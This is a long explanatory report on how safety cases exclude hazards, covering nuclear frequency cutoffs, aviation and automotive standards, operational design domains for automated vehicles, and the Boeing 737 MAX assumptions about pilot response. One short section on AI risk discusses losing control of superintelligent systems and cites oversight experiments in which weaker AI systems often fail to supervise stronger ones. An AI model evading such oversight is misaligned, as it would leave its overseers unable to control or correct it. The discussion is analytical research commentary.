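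Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors. Analysts usually calculate core damage frequency for one reactor at a time, so a hazard expected once every two million years gets the same figure whether it would destroy one core or six, and falls below a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year in either case. In a later report on sites with several reactors, the IAEA says the accident underlined the need to assess such sites against combinations of external hazards. The NRC now wants analysts to consider events that affect several reactors at once.

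Frequencies also go out of date. A flood with a core damage frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁷ when the plant opens would cross a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ if it became twice as common. EPRI describes screening results as a "snapshot in time" and says plants should revisit them when climate projections change. The IAEA's examples of changes to look for include new dams upstream and changes to industrial or military sites within 30 kilometres. This only helps if somebody has kept the original calculation and has the job of repeating it.

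### What a cutoff saves

EPRI defends screening on the grounds that nobody could analyse every conceivable hazard in detail, and that analysts should spend their time on the ones that matter most. Fiely and colleagues make the same case with figures from the AP1000. Earthquakes account for 41 per cent of its total core damage frequency of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and fires for 32 per cent. But the cutoff falls as plants get safer, so engineers have to study meteorite strikes that they could ignore at older, more dangerous plants, even though both kinds of plant are equally likely to be hit. Fiely and colleagues doubt that this work improves anyone's safety.

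One proposal is to set the cutoff at 1 per cent of the risk from all hazards, which for the AP1000 would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Another is to drop events so destructive that a nuclear accident would add little to the harm, such as a meteorite more than 1.5 kilometres across or a supervolcano within 60 miles. This is reasonable for the meteorite, which would be a global catastrophe, but less convincing for the volcano, because fallout from the plant could reach people who had survived the eruption.

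They are surely right that a week spent on fires is worth more than a week spent on meteorites. But their rough estimate for meteorites is only about 3 per cent of the AP1000's total, so an engineer could save work by adding 3 per cent to the total and stopping there. Refining the estimate until it falls below the cutoff takes longer, and engineers do it only because the rules require them either to drop a hazard or to model it in detail.

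### "Practically eliminated" accidents

A low estimated frequency may not be enough to justify excluding the worst nuclear accidents. If the core melts, the plant could release radioactive material before the emergency services can act, or release so much that no one can limit protective measures to a particular area or period. Designers have to show that they have "practically eliminated" accidents with such releases. The IAEA accepts this if the accident is physically impossible or if there is high confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

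People disagree about how far the second ground can rest on a calculated probability. Joint Project (2023), a group of European NGOs and research institutes, argues that designers cannot claim practical elimination "solely based on compliance with a general cut-off probabilistic value". On this view, a figure such as 10⁻⁷ can support the claim but cannot establish it by itself.

Physical impossibility is a stronger ground for excluding a hazard than low frequency because it does not depend on an estimate of frequency. For example, hydrogen cannot burn in a containment building filled with nitrogen, though this holds only while the nitrogen is there, so somebody has to monitor it. Engineers cannot show that every severe accident is impossible. A steel pressure vessel could in principle burst, and few plants could contain the result. The argument that it will not burst has to rest on the quality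 of the steel, the welding and the inspections, with a probability calculation in support.

Joint Project makes the stronger argument, I think for a reason that also applies outside the nuclear industry. Designers who declare an accident practically eliminated need not show that the plant could limit its consequences, so if they are wrong, the public has no demonstrated protection from it. An average estimate of 10⁻⁷ with a wide margin of error does not give the high confidence that the definition requires.

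### Aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators require any failure that would be catastrophic, typically one that destroys the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The people who chose that figure wanted to limit the combined probability of all such failures. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, which gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each a hundredth of the budget. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each just meeting the target, would have a total probability of five times the budget.

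The aviation figure is a target that the results of the analysis must meet, whereas a nuclear cutoff determines which hazards get a detailed analysis. Aviation regulators also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable engineers calculate that failure to be.

Carmakers mostly grade rare situations instead of dropping them. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers ask how often a driver is in a situation where a given malfunction would be dangerous. They combine this exposure class with the severity of the harm and the driver's ability to control the vehicle, and the result sets how rigorous the development work must be, from level A up to level D. For a malfunction that could kill and that drivers could hardly control, the levels are:

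| Exposure class | How often drivers meet the situation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | On almost every drive | D |
| E3 | Once a month or more | C |
| E2 | A few times a year | B |
| E1 | Less than once a year | A |
| E0 | So rarely that engineers consider it "incredible" | None |

Only E0 is an exclusion. As with the flood, however, dividing a situation into narrower ones can lower its exposure class. Drivers often meet wet roads but seldom meet a wet bend at night with a cyclist alongside, so a very detailed list of situations would put each one in a lower class. ISO 26262 tells engineers not to let the level of detail lower the result.

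The classes also apply to one vehicle at a time, and engineers are not supposed to count how many the company sells. A situation that each driver meets once in a hundred years belongs in E1, even though ten million drivers will together meet it 100,000 times a year.

### Probability thresholds for severe AI risks

Applying a frequency cutoff to severe AI accidents requires an estimate of how often they occur. The formula that Fiely and colleagues use for solar flares would turn ten years without a catastrophe into an estimate of 0.05 per year. That is 50,000 times the NRC's cutoff for a reactor hazard. The true rate may be far lower, but a short record without catastrophes cannot justify dropping the hazard. AI developers have mostly based their thresholds on what a model can do, which they can test, rather than on how often it will cause a disaster.

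In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI companies should calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they release one. He cited the precedent of Arthur Compton, who considered the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere before it took place. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark published with Joshua Engels and colleagues the same year, estimated how often a weaker AI system can successfully oversee a stronger one, which is one input to such a calculation. With a capability gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, the estimated success rate was about 52 per cent in a debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent in three other games.

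These results come from simple games, and turning them into a probability of catastrophe would take many assumptions. But they count against any argument that drops loss of control as too rare to analyse, because anyone who relies on this kind of oversight would have to explain why it will fail so much less often in practice.

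## Limiting operating conditions in automated driving

Heavy rain is too common for a frequency cutoff to exclude it from a safety case, but a company that builds automated vehicles can exclude it by arranging for the vehicles not to drive in it. The conditions in which the company intends the vehicles to drive make up the operational design domain (ODD).

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard, which defines an ODD as the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic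 or road features.

J3016 also grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A Level 3 system does all the driving inside its ODD but may prompt a human to take over, while a Level 4 system must operate there without relying on a human. A Level 5 system can drive everywhere, so it has no operating limits to describe.

ISO 34503, the standard that ISO (2023) published for writing ODDs down, arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy. The top three classes are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which are the things that move. An invented city taxi service might describe its ODD like this:

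| Class | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped city streets | Motorways, roadworks |
| Environment | Day and night, light rain | Heavy rain, snow, fog |
| Moving objects | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians; own speed up to 60 km/h | Trams |

The ODD description can leave out a condition that matters. In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an angle. If the ODD doesn't mention lighting, the engineers may never test for it, and the taxi will drive into a low sun without a safety argument that covers it. More detail helps, but too much can make the description unusable. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and refining the parts found to affect the vehicle.

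### What the limits remove from the argument

If a hazard arises only in excluded conditions, the safety case needs no argument about it, provided the vehicle stays inside its ODD. For example, the safety case for a taxi that never drives in snow needs no evidence that the taxi can find lane markings under snow. Such exclusions save a lot of work. In *ESPLANADE*, the final report of a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo Cars, Warg (2020) says there may be too many relevant driving situations to list.

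The proviso needs its own argument. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* that the safety case is incomplete until its authors ensure that the vehicle will not leave the ODD. Hawkins asks developers to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A company that excludes heavy rain therefore doesn't have to argue that its taxis can drive in it, but must still argue that they can detect it and stop safely.

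Researchers differ on how much anyone can claim about a vehicle outside its operational design domain (ODD). Heyn and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, hold that nobody can guarantee its behaviour there to any level of safety. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, want every safety case to claim that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and remains so outside it. To meet the second claim, the system has to recognise the boundary, cross it safely and follow a strategy for minimising risk on the other side, but it does not have to continue the journey.

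### Four ways to keep a vehicle inside

Gyllenhammar and colleagues offer four strategies for preventing an exit, which Warg summarises:

1. Build the limit into the vehicle. If the software cannot command more than 60 km/h, nobody has to check for higher speeds during the trip.
2. Check the condition before the system accepts the trip or takes control.
3. Define the condition statically, in advance. A map of permitted roads would do this.
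4. Measure the condition with sensors during the drive.

The built-in limit is the most dependable because it needs no information about the outside world. The others depend on information that can be wrong or out of date. A check before departure is enough for something that will not change on the way, such as whether all the sensors work on a short trip, but the weather can change during the drive. Roadworks can make a map out of date. For rain, snow and fog, a company has to rely largely on measurements during the drive, and it needs a plan for when they show unsuitable conditions.

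The NDS Association, an industry body for navigation data, describes a system that combines several of these. A central server marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited. The vehicle must never activate its automation on a prohibited road or lane, and it runs its own sensor checks before activating it on an allowed one.

### Detecting an exit and responding to it

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, regard exits as inevitable for any vehicle on real roads, and they work through part of a safety argument for one. Their example is an automated truck that runs between depots. Its ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, and three smaller claims support it:

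- The truck correctly determines the type of road and the amount of snowfall.
- It recognises when those values amount to an exit.
- That recognition triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring the truck to a stable stop.

The template they start from lacks the third claim, which they add to show how an argument can be extended. A truck that detected the snow perfectly but kept driving could still satisfy the other two claims.

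Loba and colleagues also propose monitoring measures once the truck is in service, such as how often it fails to detect heavy snow and how often a manoeuvre ends in a stable stop. If the truck misses snow too often, the company might fit better sensors, narrow the ODD, or decide that it set the threshold wrongly and move it. Moving the threshold is by far the cheapest option, so a reviewer should ask why the old threshold was wrong.

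These figures, called safety performance indicators, come from UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. UL 4600 requires a developer to define the ODD, to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe within it, and to deal with departures from it. The standard doesn't set limits on conditions such as rain, so a company can choose almost any ODD, but it has to justify that choice and what the vehicle does at the ODD's boundary.

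York's guidance covers the boundary of the operating conditions in more detail. Developers examine what happens when the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, and re-enters. In each situation, they ask whether the system might detect the boundary too early or too late, miss it, detect one that isn't there, or keep its conclusion for too short or too long a time. If the intensity of a shower varies around the limit, a taxi could switch its automation off and on every few seconds, so it may be safer for the taxi to treat itself as outside the boundary for some minimum period.

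Sensors are imprecise and slow, so the system usually needs a margin. York's example is a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but works to a simpler limit of 12 km/h. The drone loses some flying time in safe weather, but it doesn't have to measure the true boundary exactly.

When a vehicle with a driver on board expects to leave its ODD, it can hand over control. Warg describes three ways for this to go wrong even if both parties are competent. Each may believe that the other is driving, one may have to take over before it is ready, or the handover may drag on until nobody is driving properly. York's guidance reports that a driver can need around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. A truck at 80 km/h covers nearly 800 metres in that time, so it has to see the edge of its ODD coming from a long way off. (Whether drivers respond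 at all is a separate problem.)

### When the safe stop is not safe

If nobody takes over, the truck in Warg's example slows to a stop in its lane. Under J3016, this would be a minimal risk condition if it is stable and reduces the risk of a crash. Standing still in a motorway lane in heavy snow, with traffic coming up behind, may still be very dangerous.

Brettin and colleagues object to calling such a stop a minimal risk *manoeuvre* if the vehicle has not checked its surroundings first. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle following, and found that this could be unsafe under their assumptions. Loba and colleagues' success rate would not reflect this problem, because a truck that always reached a stable stop would score 100 per cent wherever it stopped.

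The minimal risk manoeuvre also takes place in the conditions that the safety case excluded. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD. A remote operator takes over and starts to drive it through, but the connection fails. The operator can no longer stop the car, and the automated system may be unable to stop it properly because no one designed it for roadworks. They propose limiting the ODD, for both the automated system and the remote operator, to conditions in which a minimal risk manoeuvre is possible. The car could then enter the roadworks only if some system on board could bring it to an adequate stop there.

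This is a good rule, and it would suit the taxi company too. Heavy rain could stay outside the ODD for ordinary driving, but the company would have to design and test a stop in heavy rain. It will need more than one kind of stop. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues for a hierarchy of stops for different failures. A taxi with working cameras might pull into a side street, while one that has lost them might have no better option than to brake gently where it is.

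Engineers usually decide which stop is acceptable, but the passengers and other road users bear the risk. York's guidance therefore recommends documenting and communicating the reasons for the decision, though it does not specify what a cyclist who disagrees could do.

### A thousand taxis in the rain

Suppose the taxi company has 1,000 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, and that each meets excluded heavy rain once per 500 hours of driving:

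(1,000 × 10) / 500 = 20 exits per day

If one safe stop in 1,000 fails, the fleet has one failure every 50 days. A passenger who takes a taxi twice a week may never see an exit, and an engineer could run hundreds of test stops without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 taxis with the same failure rate would have two failures a day.

The calculation assumes that the taxis always detect the rain. If they miss one case in 100, a taxi drives on in heavy rain every five days, ten times as often as a stop fails. How dangerous that is remains unclear, since the company excluded heavy rain and may never have tested the taxis in it. But the company would be mistaken to spend its whole budget on perfecting the stop.

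The risk also depends on whether the exits happen together. If all the taxis work in one city, the same storm may affect them all. An average of 20 exits per day could then mean none for seven weeks and 1,000 in one afternoon. The expected number of failed stops would still be one per 50 days, but about a thousand taxis would be stopped on wet streets at once, possibly in the way of ambulances. An argument that treats each stop separately would not account for this.

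### Where the method breaks down

#### Conditions the vehicle cannot sense

Researchers at inIT, a German institute for industrial IT, say in a poster on monitoring ODDs that an ODD exit needs a trigger the vehicle can detect. They give the example of road friction. A camera can classify a road surface as wet or dry, but they note a lack of algorithms for estimating friction directly. It is therefore hard to keep a vehicle within an ODD that excludes slippery roads, even though the exclusion is easy to write.

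Developers can use a stand-in for the condition they want to exclude. York's guidance describes a car whose ODD sets a maximum rainfall, and which stops when its automatic wipers switch to their rapid setting. The wipers switch at a lower intensity than the ODD allows, so the car stops before the rain reaches the maximum. For ice, developers might exclude every day below 3°C, though this would also rule out many safe journeys. Either stand-in works only while it reliably tracks the condition, and York's guidance notes that sensors drift with age.

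#### Boundaries that move during the trip

The taxi can also start a trip inside its operational design domain (ODD) and be outside it ten minutes later on the same road, because the weather has changed. York's guidance includes a marine example, in which a ship can navigate itself while the channel is wide enough but has to pass control back and forth with its crew as the width varies. The ship can choose a wider route, but a car cannot change the weather, according to the guidance.

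CEDR, the association of European road authorities, says that road authorities help automated vehicles most by warning them in advance about conditions beyond the range of the vehicles' sensors. It examines bad weather, roadworks, traffic jams and tunnels as cases.

Brettin and colleagues read J3016 as allowing a system to operate briefly outside its ODD after a rapid change in the environment, such as sudden bad weather or obscured lane lines, without necessarily counting this as an exit. This is sensible, since an immediate stop is often worse than a few more seconds of driving. But two companies could report very different numbers of exits for the same behaviour if they define "briefly" differently.

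#### Domains drawn around test results

Hawkins says developers may need to restrict the operating conditions further if they cannot show that the vehicle is safe within them. An operational design domain (ODD) ought to work this way, but a company can also improve its safety record by narrowing the ODD and leaving the vehicle unchanged.

Suppose a company tests its taxis in 20 equally difficult districts, and they make an average of one serious error per district. By chance, about seven districts will have no errors. If the company draws its ODD around those seven, its record inside the ODD will be perfect, but it should expect about seven errors there in another trial of the same length. The company can avoid this problem by fixing the boundary first and then collecting new evidence inside it.

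Boundaries drawn this way can also have odd gaps. York's guidance imagines a medical system that detects tumours only in patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because those are the ages in its training data. The limit accurately reflects that data, but a doctor could easily forget it because nothing about the disease explains why a 55-year-old is excluded.

#### Rare objects

Restricting weather or roads cannot prevent some hazards, such as a mattress falling off the van in front. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues want a method that accounts for everything an automated vehicle might face in operation, including rare, high-risk events. An animal running into the road is one such event. A company could exclude animals from the operational design domain (ODD) on paper, but the vehicle cannot avoid an animal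 it has not yet detected, and by the time its sensors detect one, it is too late to leave the ODD in an orderly way.

The safety case must therefore cover such objects even though they are rare. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for tests that cover all essential scenarios in the design, which leaves a company to decide which ones are essential.

### Limits that only the manual enforces

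Drivers can often switch on a Level 2 driving system in conditions its maker did not design it for. US investigators have criticised this for years.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot engaged drove into a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot for that kind of road, but that the car let the driver use it there. In 2017 the board recommended that Tesla and several other carmakers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver also died. This time the NTSB found that Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could operate had contributed to the crash. It also faulted the road safety regulator, the National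 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for having no way to check whether carmakers had added such limits.

Tesla answered that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. The company was right that J3016 leaves the driver responsible for supervising, but this defence makes the ODD merely advisory. The safety claim still depends on the car being on a suitable road, and Tesla relies on the driver to ensure this, even though the driver may not have read the manual.

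NHTSA later came to a similar view. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over concerns that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and issued a software update as the remedy. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

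It is hard to tell how many of those deaths an enforced ODD would have prevented. The two Florida drivers were inattentive as well as outside the ODD, and people also crash on roads within it. Still, a carmaker whose maps show which road the car is on has little excuse for stating that limit only in the manual instead of enforcing it. This is less true of limits on road friction, which the driver may be able to judge better than the car can.

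### Why a narrow domain can be the honest choice

An operational design domain (ODD) lets a company release a new automated vehicle on a few streets in good weather, state those limits, and expand them when it has grounds to. The alternatives are to wait until the vehicle can drive anywhere, which may take decades, or to release it everywhere on thin evidence. *System and ODD descriptions and their consequences for Vehicle Safety* (Kuhn, Thonhofer and colleagues) describes starting with a limited ODD and expanding it as the general pattern for automated driving functions. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, adds that users must know a system's true capabilities and limitations to avoid misusing it.

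Starting with limited operating conditions also yields better evidence. The company can learn which conditions the vehicle handles poorly while few people are exposed. If it publishes a list of excluded conditions, people can also see where it has not shown the vehicle to be safe. A vague claim that a taxi is "safe in normal driving" excludes just as many conditions but doesn't identify them.

Expanding the operational design domain (ODD) still requires a new safety argument, because a million miles driven on dry roads provide very little evidence of safety on wet ones. There will be commercial pressure to treat success in the first ODD as proof of general competence, even though the first few streets are likely to be the easiest in the city.

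### The rules in late 2026

The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are set out in UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Their central requirement is that an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, UN News (2026) reports. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, specifies that this comparison applies within the vehicle's defined ODD.

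Manufacturers must also build a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release. The rules rely heavily on both, so how the manufacturer describes the ODD is important. However, the working group that drafted the rules listed a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the topics the first versions did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. Until there is one, two manufacturers can use "heavy rain" to mean different amounts of rainfall.

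What happens after an exit is also unsettled. The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a vehicle falls back to. This is more careful than "minimal risk condition", since a stop can reduce the risk without minimizing it. In September 2026 a paper from the British delegation listed open questions about how to define this condition, how to assess the risk, how to handle feature deactivation, and what obligations follow once a vehicle reaches the condition. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the paper for the group's October meeting in Sydney.

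National regulators are adding their own rules. China plans mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and stronger rules on user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA is updating its guidance, which remains voluntary, and began taking comments in July 2026. The 15 proposed chapters include one on safety cases and one on roadworks, but none has the ODD in its title. Earlier American guidance, quoted by the French transport department DGITM (2022), already called for manufacturers to define and document an ODD for each system.

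### Domains for general AI systems

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) claims that any software has an ODD, including software built with machine learning, because its designers had some range of conditions in mind. Its example is a small network of connected devices that can send 10 packets of data per second up to a stated level of radio interference. Engineers can measure both the data rate and the interference. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, suggests ODDs for trains, mobile robots and logistics. One limit might be that nobody is in the robot's work area.

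Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extends the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to general models such as GPT-3. She argues that without an ODD, assessing their risks is intractable because they have too many applications to consider. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than assessing flying machines in general. By analogy, she wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

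Her proposed ODD has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (such as training data or an interface), legally protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the combinations looking for hazards. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier trained on data that underrepresents some groups misses cancers in patients who are not white.

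This is a useful way to find hazards, but it differs from an ODD in J3016. A taxi can measure rain and stop when there is too much. Most of Khlaaf's categories describe who and what might be affected, and the model has no obvious way to detect that it has left them. The skin cancer example also shows why exclusion can be the wrong response. A developer could make the safety claim easier to support by restricting the classifier to white patients, but doctors would then either not use the tool on other patients or use it on them anyway.

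A narrower product, such as a chatbot for school mathematics that excludes medical advice, is more promising. If the chatbot recognises a medical question, it can decline to answer, which is much easier than stopping a taxi safely in traffic. Recognising the question is harder, because a pupil could use the same words to ask how to convert milligrams to millilitres for homework or for a dose of medicine. The developer would need to know how often the chatbot misses medical questions, just as the trucking company needs to know how often its sensors miss snow.

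## Counting on operators and users to respond correctly

When an automated truck hands control back at the edge of its ODD, its safety case relies on the driver to notice the request, understand it and act in time. Engineers call this taking credit for the operator. They can then rate a fault as less serious than its physical effects suggest, because they expect somebody to catch it.

A safety case that relies on operators and users to respond correctly needs evidence of how often they do, just as it does when it relies on a warning label. Assuming a correct response without that evidence excludes every situation in which someone doesn't respond correctly.

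The assumed success rate has a large effect on the result:

rate of uncorrected faults = rate of faults × fraction that people fail to catch

Suppose a fault occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If operators recover from it 99 per cent of the time, the rate of uncorrected faults is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour. If they recover 70 per cent of the time, the rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, thirty times higher. To make up the difference in hardware, engineers would have to make the fault thirty times rarer.

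### Controllability classes in cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262 to decide how far they can count on drivers to control a malfunction. The standard also grades how often drivers meet a dangerous situation. Engineers put each malfunction in one of four controllability classes, and Automotive IQ's *Car safety* lists their names. The last column below gives the level of rigour required for a malfunction that could kill, in a situation that drivers meet on almost every trip.

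| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can usually avoid harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | D |

A carmaker that reclassifies a malfunction from C3 to C1 therefore lowers the required level from D to B without changing the car. If it can justify a C0 rating, the standard requires no special rigour.

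These percentages are hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of drivers can cope, a tester needs 29 drivers in a row to succeed. To be equally confident that at least 99 per cent can cope, the tester needs 299. If only 90 per cent of drivers could cope, a trial with 20 drivers would still produce no failures about one time in eight. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that engineers have to make many assumptions to reach a rating, even with the examples in the standard.

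### Putting a number on human error

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of operator error, which they include in the same model as pump and valve failures. The analyst identifies the action that the safety case depends on, separates diagnosing the problem from carrying out the response, takes a base error rate for each, and adjusts it for the working conditions.

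In SPAR-H, a method that Gertman and colleagues (2005) wrote for the NRC, the base rates are 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. Analysts multiply them by factors for eight conditions, including available time, stress, training and the quality of displays. Suppose that operators have barely enough time to diagnose a fault (× 10), are under extreme stress (× 5) and face a moderately complex problem (× 2). The multipliers come to 100, which would make error certain, so with three or more adverse conditions SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the answer below one:

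P(error) = (0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 99 + 1) ≈ 0.5

The same operator who would misdiagnose 1 fault in 100 under ordinary conditions now misdiagnoses one in two.

Adding a second checker helps less than it seems. If two checkers each miss 1 error in 100 and work independently, they both miss 1 in 10,000. But the second checker may trust the first, or the same display may mislead them both. Under the rule for high dependence in Swain and Guttmann's (1983) human reliability handbook, the second checker misses about half the errors the first missed, so 1 error in 200 gets past both.

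The base rates and multipliers rest partly on expert judgement, and simulators give a rough check on them. In an international study at Norway's Halden laboratory, 14 crews of reactor operators dealt with a burst tube in a steam generator. One crew was too slow to identify and isolate the damaged generator in the basic version of the accident, but seven were too slow when a second fault hid the usual radiation signals. A sample of 14 crews is too small to confirm an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but the comparison shows how much the credit given to operator action can depend on what operators see.

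*AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance on aircraft safety assessments, rejects quantitative assessment of crew errors as not currently feasible. This avoids false precision, but it means that once a manufacturer is allowed to count on a pilot's action, the calculation includes no probability that the pilot will get it wrong.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

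The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in ordinary flight, as it did on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people in total.

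Boeing had identified unintended activation as a hazard. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, re-trim the aircraft immediately and follow a memorised procedure if necessary, all without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", a class below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing chose this classification partly because it judged that pilots could react within four seconds.

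A major failure may typically occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic one. The rule against single failures also covers only those whose outcome is classified as catastrophic. MCAS acted on one sensor at a time, so the assumption that pilots would respond correctly made that design acceptable too.

#### Where the four seconds came from

GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of aircraft manufacturers, traces the figure to FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a fault and one to three seconds to react. But test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond. A panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the MAX found no studies to support these times, and a NASA experiment with working airline pilots found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

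The US House Transportation Committee's investigation of the crashes found that in late 2012 a Boeing test pilot in the company's own simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the episode in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. One slow response is enough to refute the idea that any trained pilot will react in four seconds, though not to establish a failure rate, and it ought to have led to more tests.

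#### What the simulator left out

Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail directly, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to work out which of several problems mattered most, whereas the test pilots had only one to recognise. The NTSB noted that neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment evaluated the alerts' combined effect.

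Some of the omissions were deliberate. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA in a presentation quoted by the House Transportation Committee that engineers had identified false sensor data but left it out of one failure analysis "per Engineering judgment". They had also considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

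Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots that switching off the electric trim was the remedy, whatever had moved the tail. On the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash, the crew did this after several MCAS activations and landed safely. The procedure could therefore work, but a crew that recognized the need for it could still start it too late. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches too, but their aircraft was already badly out of trim. They had to keep pulling back on the controls, and the flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash.

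After the first crash, the FAA estimated the risk of leaving the fleet in service, assuming that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. Even so, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life unless Boeing fixed MCAS. If 30 pilots in 100 failed and the predicted crashes rose in proportion, the figure would be more than 450. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second aircraft crashed three months later.

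Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and the company used them for all its models. The NTSB therefore addressed its seven recommendations of September 2019 to the FAA. It asked the agency to require Boeing, and then all other airliner manufacturers, to reassess such hazards with every alert that might accompany them, and to improve designs, procedures or training where needed. It also asked the FAA to warn foreign regulators, to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules, and to set and enforce standards for systems that show crews which action to take first.

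### What the certification rules require now

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, as quoted by GAMA, bars the FAA from approving a new airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other validation. This ban applies only after the FAA issues related regulations. The act also requires manufacturers to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their evaluations.

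FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the main safety rule, requires an aircraft to give the crew information about unsafe conditions in time for them to act, and requires its design to minimise crew errors. The rule lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of which is among the seven from 2019. In the accompanying guidance, FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and not to use crew action in place of proper design. It also warns that the number of simultaneous failures may affect how well a crew performs.

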